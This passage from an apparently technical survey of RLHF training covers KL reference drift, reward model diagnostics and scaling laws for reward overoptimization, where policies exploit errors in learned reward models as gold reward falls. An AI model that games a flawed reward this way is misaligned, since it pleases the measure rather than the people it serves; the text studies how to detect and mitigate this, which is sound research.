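Moving the reference also changes what the policy trains towards. As before, the optimal policy for reward model r₁, reference π₀ and penalty λ (many papers write β) is

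π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/λ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If the team then makes π₁ the reference and trains to the optimum for r₂, the result is

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/λ) ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/λ)

After K rounds,

π_K ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)/λ)

The final policy is optimal for the sum of all the reward models, including those the team has discarded. Equivalently, it is optimal for their average with a penalty of only λ/K. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt still doesn't change the policy, but a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely counts twice as much in the sum.

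Suppose that r₁ overrates a habit, such as opening with a compliment, by one point, and that λ is 0.5. After the first round, a response with the habit is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to an equally good response without it. The team notices and trains r₂, which gives the habit no credit. If the reference is now π₁, the habit stays 7.4 times as likely, because r₂ doesn't penalize it. To undo this increase, r₂ would have to score the habit one point too low. With π₀ as the reference in both rounds, the second optimum would not include the increase.

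If the reward model never changes, the sum is K · r₁, and K rounds have the same optimum as one round with the penalty λ/K. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this case for image generators and call the effect accumulated tilting. As K grows, the optimal policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, which is dangerous if the reward is imperfect. They add that a moving-average reference usually slows the accumulation without stopping it.

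One reward in their experiments measured whether text in a picture was legible. When the moving reference followed the policy quickly, training converged faster, but the KL from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and the pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. They therefore kept the moving reference for one part of the objective and added a separate penalty towards a fixed version of the pretrained model. Their method reached 0.92 on text accuracy and matched the original model's 0.87 on ImageReward, a preference score it had not trained on. An earlier method with a moving reference reached 0.97 on text accuracy but −0.81 on ImageReward. The two methods differ in more than the fixed penalty, so we can't attribute the whole gap to that penalty.

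Some evidence also favours resets. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference led language models to flatter regions, where small parameter changes alter the reward less, and that the reward model was more accurate there. Resets also improved results on a summarisation task. Zhang and Ba raised a small model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9% by combining a moving-average reference with a better KL estimator. The rewards in their reasoning tasks were reliable, so the policy had less to exploit.

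These results are compatible with the formula because it describes rounds that reach their exact optimum, and real rounds stop earlier. With the λ of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a one-point advantage would make a response e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely at the optimum. No run gets near that, and the number of training steps limits the policy far more than the penalty does. The formula also assumes a penalty on the KL of whole responses. Zhang and Ba show that the token-level penalty common in GRPO has a different gradient, because it leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. Accumulated tilting is a reason to keep logging KL from the initial policy, especially when the training reference moves and the reward is a learned model.

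### Reward model loss and accuracy

A rise in reward model loss towards log 2 ≈ 0.693, the value for a model that has learned nothing, can come from harder pairs as well as from a failing reward model. If people split 90% to 10% on every pair, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.325, because it can't predict which labels will go against the majority. If they split 60% to 40%, the lowest possible average loss is 0.673. The loss can therefore double as the policy improves and its responses become more alike in quality, even if the reward model is still as good as possible.

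A reward model can have a loss above 0.693 and still rank pairs better than a coin flip. Suppose it ranks 60% of pairs correctly and always scores the two responses three points apart. Its loss is about 1.25, because the gap is as large on the pairs it gets wrong as on those it gets right. Shrinking the gaps to 0.41 points lowers the loss to 0.673 without changing any rankings. Plotting accuracy next to the loss helps distinguish poor ranking from oversized gaps, since accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps.

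Falling loss can be equally misleading. In *Cooper*, the reward model trains on pairs that each contain a correct response from the policy and a version that another language model has altered to make it incorrect. The loss could fall because the reward model has learned to spot the alterations, which would not help it judge the policy's own mistakes. The method also skips questions for which it can't build a valid pair. As the policy learns to solve more questions, harder ones enter the average loss, so the mix of pairs changes even if the list of questions doesn't. When a policy trains alongside a discriminator, the discriminator's loss can also rise because the policy has become better at imitating its target.

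Accuracy on an old test set and accuracy on the current policy's responses measure different things. Nie and colleagues tested four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons collected between September and December 2024. The rows below give the last batch each model trained on.

| Trained on data through | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
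| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A curve that tracked only the September batch would be nearly flat, rising from 72.5% to 74.2% accuracy. But on each new batch, the existing reward model was only 55.7% to 61.9% accurate, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. In comparisons from live chats, the September model was 60.8% accurate on its own batch and 50.3% on the next.

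The table also helps to separate unfamiliar pairs from hard ones. The September model ranked 57.2% of the October pairs correctly, and the model that had trained on October data ranked 72.1% correctly. The October pairs were therefore learnable, and the drop came mostly from unfamiliarity. This conclusion holds only if none of the models trained on the test pairs, since memorising them would produce the same recovery. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, attributed their reward model's falling accuracy on newer data to harder comparisons.

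Noisy labels can hide real improvement. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, training on unanimous labels left accuracy unchanged at 59.0%. On the test pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, so accuracy on them can reveal a change but shouldn't be taken as accuracy on everything the policy writes.

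Even steady accuracy on a good benchmark gives limited reassurance about a reward model. Hong and colleagues report that their co-trained reward model stayed near 89.7% on a fixed benchmark of mathematical answers. The version they left unchanged scored 89.4% on the same benchmark, yet the policy trained against it learned to collect almost the maximum reward while its accuracy on mathematics problems collapsed. The benchmark contained other models' answers, so it did not test the reward model on what this policy had learned to write. Testing that requires fresh labels on the current policy's responses.

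### Stale critics and stored rewards

When a team replaces the reward model, the critic keeps predicting the old scores for a while, so its value loss should jump at once. Suppose the critic's errors average zero and have a mean square of 0.04. If the new reward model scores everything 0.6 lower, its predictions will be 0.6 too high on average, and the mean squared error will rise tenfold, to 0.04 + 0.6² = 0.40, before the policy is updated.

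The level at which the critic's loss settles after a jump suggests the cause. If the new scores differ only by a constant offset, the loss should return to about 0.04 once the critic has adjusted. If the scores spread twice as widely, the loss of an equally good critic will settle near 0.16, four times as high. A lasting rise of some other size may mean that the new rewards are harder to predict. Resetting the KL reference can also cause a jump if the critic predicts a reward that includes the KL penalty.

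To check whether a reward change caused a jump in value loss, the team can compute the loss on the same saved responses with the old rewards and with the new ones. If the loss is high only with the new rewards, the reward change caused the jump. Briefly training the critic alone, with the policy frozen, then lets it adjust to the new rewards before its errors distort the policy updates.

Some algorithms also store past experience and reuse it, so after a few reward model updates two identical responses can carry different rewards, and the critic can't fit both. Lee and colleagues describe two ways around this in robotics. Learning only from fresh experience, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids old rewards, but the critic still has to adjust. PEBBLE instead relabels the stored experience to bring all its rewards up to date.

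For a language model, relabelling means running the new reward model over the stored text, then recomputing the returns and advantages that depended on the old scores. This gives the critic consistent targets, but it still needs training to fit them, and the stored responses still come from older policies. PEBBLE outperformed a PPO-based method in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, but the two use different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of relabelling.

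Stored datasets need the same care. Nie and colleagues rebuilt a training set with each new version of the chat model, keeping only responses whose reward model score exceeded a threshold. A threshold chosen for one reward model may let through far more or far fewer responses under the next, so it needs to be reset when the responses are rescored.

### Telling the causes apart

| Curve | What can move it | Extra measurement |
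|---|---|---|
| KL from the initial policy | Policy drift; longer responses | KL per token and response length |
| KL from the last round's policy | Movement within the round; a new reference | KL from a saved copy of the initial policy |
| KL from a moving average | The policy's speed; the averaging rate η | KL from the initial policy |
| Total reward, or a loss that includes a KL penalty | The policy; the reward model; a new reference | Reward model score and KL as separate curves |
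| Reward model loss | Harder or easier pairs; noisier labels; wider score gaps; a worse reward model | Accuracy on the same pairs, and several people's labels for each pair |
| Reward model accuracy on an old test set | Changes in the reward model only | Accuracy on newly labelled responses from the current policy |
| Reward model accuracy on the current policy's responses | Unfamiliar pairs; harder pairs; a worse reward model | Accuracy after retraining on some of the new pairs and testing on the rest |
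| Value loss | A fast-changing policy; new reward offsets or scale; a new KL reference | Value loss on the same saved responses with old and new rewards |

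## What happens to gold reward when the proxy stays fixed

Even with a fixed reward model, you can't tell from the logged reward whether the responses are getting better. Having people judge the responses at many points along many runs is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward. Many later measurements of overoptimization follow their design.

### How the gold–proxy method works

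The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n selects harder, and the usual formula for the resulting KL from the initial policy is

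KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 responses correspond to about 5.9 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, but picked a muddled answer about a tornado from 100. The chosen response's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

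### Two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and R the average gold reward, with the initial policy at zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both laws, α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly it wears off.

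The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its location.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and a gold reward of β · d* at the peak.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3 in a reinforcement learning run, then log d* = 1/0.3 − 1 ≈ 2.33, so d* ≈ 10.3. The gold reward peaks at about 106 nats, where it equals 0.3 × 10.3 ≈ 3.1.

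| KL from initial policy (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 213 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 425 | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| 786 | 28.0 | 0 |

This curve is nearly flat around its peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL loses about 5% of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice the peak's KL loses about 8%. These percentages hold for any positive α and β, so a team that accepts the law doesn't need to stop exactly at the peak.

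Predicting the peak is much harder, because its location depends exponentially on α/β. If β falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak moves from 106 to 403 nats and its height rises from 3.1 to 5.0. A small error in the fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak hundreds of nats away from the real one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the law's prediction held. The reinforcement learning law has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) has a finite slope there but extrapolated substantially worse. Their prediction about retraining the proxy in rounds is based on the original reinforcement learning law.

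### What moves the peak

With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Under the law, a larger proxy therefore helps mainly by delaying the decline in gold reward.

More data also helped, though α and β followed no clear trend with the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average validation loss of 0.686, close to the chance level of 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

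Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL, runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward, but the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward, so the penalty improved the proxy curve without improving the policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

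PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. Ten nats is extreme for best-of-n but early in many PPO runs, so we can't use KL to compare how much the two methods have optimised. Their gold curves look more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak.

### Why the proxy curve can't locate the peak

Gao and colleagues did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. At high KL it seemed to grow roughly linearly with √KL, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly. When they fitted the gold-score formulas to the proxy scores instead, the fitted values were too low at higher KLs.

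Someone who sees only the proxy curve can't tell from its shape when to stop, because the curve doesn't bend where the gold reward peaks. They also can't calculate how far the proxy score should have risen and treat any excess as a warning, because there is no reliable law for the proxy score. In the example above, a proxy reward proportional to √KL would double between 106 and 425 nats, while the gold reward would fall from 3.1 to 1.9.

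Discounting the proxy score by a fixed percentage doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, and the expected rise in gold reward would be

rise in gold = rise in proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy reward, so it would lag behind but never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data.

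### Ensembles and noisy labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

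They then replaced the single proxy with five that differed only in their random seeds. The policy's reward was the average of the five scores, the lowest of them, or the average minus a penalty for their variance. With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three methods beat the average single proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, only the plain average overoptimized within the limit of 12,500 responses, or 8.4 nats.

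Under PPO, taking the lowest score from several proxies or penalising variance among their scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered gold reward considerably.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty because the two teams made different comparisons. Coste and colleagues compared gold rewards after a fixed number of steps, which a penalty that acts like early stopping can raise. Gao and colleagues compared gold rewards at equal KL, where early stopping makes no difference.

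Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models with human preference data. The ensembles beat single reward models, but policies still exploited errors that all the members shared, which an ensemble can't cancel out. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct alignment algorithms fit the policy to a fixed set of comparisons without training a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy still defines an implicit reward,

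r(x, y) = λ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π₀ is the reference policy. The comparisons stay fixed, but this reward changes with every policy update. Its average over the policy's own responses is exactly λ times the KL from the reference. Anyone who plots it on the policy's own responses gets the KL curve in different units, so it can't serve as evidence of improvement.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore used GPT-4 as an outside judge. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset. They trained summarisation policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using three algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of the KL constraint.

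The win rate typically rose and then fell as the KL grew. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Runs with loose constraints often did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The experiment therefore supports a rise and then a fall in win rate, but gives little reason to prefer the law with the logarithm.

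Training statistics didn't help locate the peak, because within each model size neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The loss depends only on how the policy has changed the probability of A relative to B. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B can therefore have the same loss as one that puts nearly all of it on C, which neither label covers.

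### Which findings have held up

The rise and fall has appeared again with newer models and methods, and theory now explains parts of it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, studied what happens when selection shifts probability slightly towards items with high proxy scores. They derived

gain in human rating ≈ A · √KL + B · KL

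which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. A better-correlated proxy therefore gives a steeper start, while B depends on more than the correlation. Choi and colleagues checked the formula against real human ratings, but only up to 0.10 nats, so it doesn't predict where a long run will peak. When they trained a model with DPO, it achieved about half the gain predicted for its KL.

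There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single peak under best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, as n grows, gold reward rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem is stated too broadly. It holds if gold reward, plotted against the proxy score, turns at most once. If gold reward instead rises, dips and rises again as the proxy score increases, the best-of-n curve can turn twice. A team that sees gold reward dip should therefore be careful about assuming it will keep falling.

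A KL threshold from one run doesn't transfer safely to another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 2.8B-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values similar to those where 1B and 6.9B models trained without immediate collapse.

The effect of data now has a clearer form. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the best achievable gain grows like

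√( min(log M, KL) )

where M is the number of comparisons. Once the KL reaches roughly log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6, and doubling the data adds only 0.7. The predicted limit can't be used as a stopping point for PPO, which spends KL much less efficiently than the idealised procedure in the theory.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a formula based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. A formula based on plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The good fit from 600 comparisons upwards also makes a sharp threshold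 at 2,000 unlikely, and that threshold may have been specific to Gao and colleagues' setup. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of stored responses, so nobody has yet shown that the law holds when a policy is trained. They also added new prompts along with new comparisons, so the variety of prompts may account for some of the gain.

Larger reward models still help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies against language models that pick the better of two stories. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a frozen judge with 32 billion supplied the gold ratings. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges larger than the policy generally gave better results than smaller ones.

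Accuracy on fixed test data poorly predicted which judge would train the best policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered directly, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold reward in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. These results weaken a tentative suggestion by Gao and colleagues that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust.

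The evidence on policy size is mixed. With the reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, a 4-billion one around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. But this compares policies by training step, and a larger policy may cover more KL per step. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the original finding. It compares policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against a weak AI grader. As training went on, a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of the newly credited points, and that share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

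### How far to trust a gold reward model

In the riddle example, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 responses. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole answer was better by the study's definition.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback with language models, also tested for overoptimization using human labels for both training and evaluation. The win rate rose and then fell as proxy reward increased, so overoptimization isn't an artefact of synthetic gold rewards. A mixture of 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of the training labels flipped at random, gave the same pattern.

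Policies trained on labels from a single GPT-4 annotator showed no decline, even though it agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Its judgments were much more consistent than people's, which probably made them easier for the proxy to learn. A gold judge can therefore match people well on individual comparisons and still be a misleading guide to how long it is safe to train. However, Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels and proxies smaller than the gold model, so noise isn't necessary for it.

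Errors that the gold and proxy models share are harder to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues built each set of 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. When they used one reward model to select the best of several responses, reward models built from the same pretrained model scored the selected responses higher than reward models built from the other pretrained models did. The gap remained at 3 billion parameters. A gold model related to the proxy can therefore give high scores to some of the same bad responses, which makes gold reward look too high and can make its peak appear too late. Gao and colleagues built their gold and proxy models from the same GPT-3 family.

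Raychev and colleagues' gold judge has this problem too. It belongs to the same model family as their proxies and, like the proxies that trained the best policies, answers directly, without reasoning. In a small check, a different judge compared stories from policies trained with direct judges and policies trained with reasoning judges, each at its gold peak. It preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold ranking. At its gold peak, one of these policies began 94% of its stories with the same line, which a person reading more than a few of them would notice.

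A gold model that is stronger than the proxy and comes from a different family is less likely to share the proxy's errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for its larger ones, because the gold model should be more capable than the proxy.

Gao and colleagues note that their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not between those labels and what people actually want. Even a very capable gold model leaves this second mismatch unmeasured, and it can be large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses designed to isolate superficial features, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. If a gold model is biased toward such features, a policy can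 exploit the bias while both the proxy and gold curves rise.

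## What happens to gold reward when the proxy is retrained

In video games and simulated robotics, researchers can know the true reward, so they can use it to measure how well an agent does after training on a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from agents in seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed.

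The team then tested whether timing mattered by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Agents trained with only these early comparisons did poorly on the true reward. Neither a shortage of labels nor human error can explain the difference, because both versions used the same number of labels (700 for robotics and 5,500 for Atari), all from a program that knew the true reward. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour such as the endless Pong volleys.

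Later comparisons may help less with language models than with the game and robotics agents. Those agents began untrained, and their early clips showed little of what a skilled agent would do. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so even the first comparisons involve fairly competent responses.

### What the single-round law predicts for several rounds

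Gao and colleagues used their law for a fixed proxy to predict the effect of retraining. For one round, gold reward is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL from the initial policy. Suppose a team trains in k rounds, with a new proxy each time, and each round covers a distance of d/k. One round then adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

and k rounds add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

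At the same total distance, retraining should therefore increase gold reward by β · d · log k, provided that α and β are the same in every round and the distances add.

In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single round peaked at d ≈ 10.3 with a gold reward of 3.1. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds 0.3 × 10.3 × log 4 ≈ 4.3, for a total of about 7.4.

The policy could also go further before gold reward peaks. The slope of the new formula is zero at

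d = k · exp(α/β − 1)

which is k times the single-round distance, and the gold reward there is k times as high. Each round climbs to its own peak, and the next one starts again on the steep part of a fresh curve.

| Rounds | Gold reward at d = 10.3 | KL at the predicted peak (nats) | Gold reward at the predicted peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 425 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1,700 | 12.4 |
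| 10 | 10.2 | 10,600 | 30.9 |

Gold reward can't keep growing this way, though the formula predicts that it will rise without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the last row would put the average response about 31 standard deviations above where it started.

Even at a fixed distance, the predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, because the law has infinite slope near the start. The same calculation with the log(1 + d) version gives d(α − β log(1 + d/k)), which never exceeds αd. With the same constants, that would cap the gold reward at 10.3, however often the team retrained. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to hold only up to some number of rounds.

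Retraining also doesn't change the α term. If noise makes gold reward lag behind proxy reward from the first step, the formula predicts the same lag in every round.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Gao and colleagues left the experiment for future work, and Wolf and colleagues ran a version of it with a small policy (410 million parameters) and smaller proxies (70 million or 160 million). They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers.

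Each run had four rounds. At the start of a round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled each pair. The team trained a new proxy, always from the same starting checkpoint, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, both the proxy and the gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 prompts that neither the policy nor the proxy had trained on. The team ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

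In the main configuration, each new proxy was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and policy training restarted from the initial policy every round. Over the rounds, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, and gold reward at a given KL rose. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, although some overoptimization remained.

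The team grouped measurements from all seeds by KL and averaged within each group. Some seeds may not have reached the highest KLs, so the averages there may include only the runs that moved furthest.

### New labels or more labels

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to choose the training data for each new proxy, resetting the policy to its initial version each time.

| Data for the fourth proxy | Comparisons | Gold reward in round four |
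|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Well above round one, with no collapse at high KL |
| Equal samples from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

Pooling worked best, but it also gave the fourth proxy four times as much data. More data helps even when the proxy is fixed, so pooling's advantage doesn't show that old comparisons have special value. A useful control would be a proxy trained once on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy.

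The first row is a cleaner test of whether newer data helps. The first-round proxy and this fourth-round proxy each learned from 1,000 comparisons, and both policies started from the same place, so the main difference was which policy had generated the responses. Training the proxy on newer responses prevented the collapse, which suggests that retraining has some benefit beyond the extra labels, though this configuration had only four seeds.

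Pairing responses from different policies may be an easy way to get more out of the new labels. In this experiment, both responses in a pair came from the same policy, so a proxy could learn which of two overoptimized responses was better without any example of an overoptimized response losing to an ordinary one. Bai and colleagues sometimes showed people responses from two different models, which makes that comparison directly.

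Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the proxies instead of the data. They averaged the scores of all the proxies trained so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the proxies' parameters. With 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods did much better than using the latest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

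### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting from the initial policy throws away the previous round's policy training. Wolf and colleagues tested two alternatives. One continued from the previous round's final policy. The other started from a mixture of parameters,

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous final policy

where η sets how much of the last round's training to keep.

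The continued policies did worst. They overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward at or below zero in rounds three and four. Runs that sampled data the same way but restarted each round improved every time, so the proxy data alone can't explain the failure.

Wolf and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces, so a better reward model helps little once good responses have become rare. The new comparisons may also be less informative, since a proxy learns very little from two nearly identical responses.

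The parameter mixture improved steadily but did not match restarting within four rounds, and the most overoptimized seeds did not recover. It did better with the larger proxies. Wolf and colleagues suggest that larger proxies cause less overoptimization in each round and so leave a safer policy to start the next round from.

A team that wants to keep its earlier progress should therefore start from an earlier checkpoint with a higher score from a held-out evaluator, rather than automatically continuing from the last one.

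### Checking the two assumptions

The results contradict the assumption that α and β stay constant. When each round restarted from the initial policy, the gold curve improved across rounds, whereas constant values would have produced the same curve four times. When the policy continued from an overoptimized checkpoint, the new rounds did not each repeat the first round's early rise, though they would have if the values were constant. α and β seem to get better or worse depending on the data and the state of the policy.

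The experiment provides little evidence about whether √KL adds across rounds. Restarted policies return to zero distance from the initial policy, so no distance accumulates. Continued policies began each round at a higher KL from the initial policy, but this would happen under many rules for combining distances.

The schedules also differ. In Gao and colleagues' formula, more rounds means shorter rounds, so the policy gets a new proxy before it has exploited the old one much. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps, and the first round continued far past the point where gold reward began to fall. A direct test would hold the total distance fixed, carry the policy over from one round to the next, and vary only the number of rounds.

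### Testing the discrepancy measure

Wolf and colleagues measured the distance between the standardised proxy and gold scores with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 · average k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are proxy scores for two different responses, g and g′ are gold scores, and k measures how close two numbers are:

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²)

It equals 1 when the numbers match and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width ℓ. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages cancel and the discrepancy is zero.

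The last average runs over all combinations of proxy and gold scores. It therefore loses track of which two scores belong to the same response. Suppose a prompt has five possible responses:

| Response | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 1 |

Both columns contain the same five numbers, so the two distributions are identical and their discrepancy is zero. But the proxy gives its highest score to A, the worst response, so a policy trained against it would learn to write A.

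A paired statistic detects this. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0, when perfect agreement would give 1. Another option is to count the pairs of responses that both models rank in the same order. The count here is 6 of 10, which is above chance even though the proxy scores the worst response highest. Recording the gold score of the proxy's top-scoring response therefore helps too, and here it is −2. These comparisons should use several responses to the same prompt, because a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts.

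The discrepancy can also make a proxy look worse than it is. If a proxy's score were the exponential of the gold score, the proxy would rank every response correctly. But the distribution of its scores would have a long upper tail, and the discrepancy would be above zero.

Recalculating the means at every checkpoint also hides the average levels, as it does with rewards standardised on the current batch. Proxy reward could rise by 3 points and gold reward fall by 3 without changing the discrepancy, as long as each reward varied around its mean in the same way as before.

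In the experiment, the discrepancy rose again at high KL in every round, and fastest in the first, so an increase can be a useful warning. A low value is weaker evidence, because proxies trained only on the latest data had consistently low discrepancies in round four, but pooling data across rounds still produced higher gold reward.

### Human judgments of retrained models

Bai and colleagues had people judge the results of retraining. Their best models came from about five weeks of roughly weekly updates, but those models also had more data and better training settings than the earlier ones. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison with 52-billion-parameter models.

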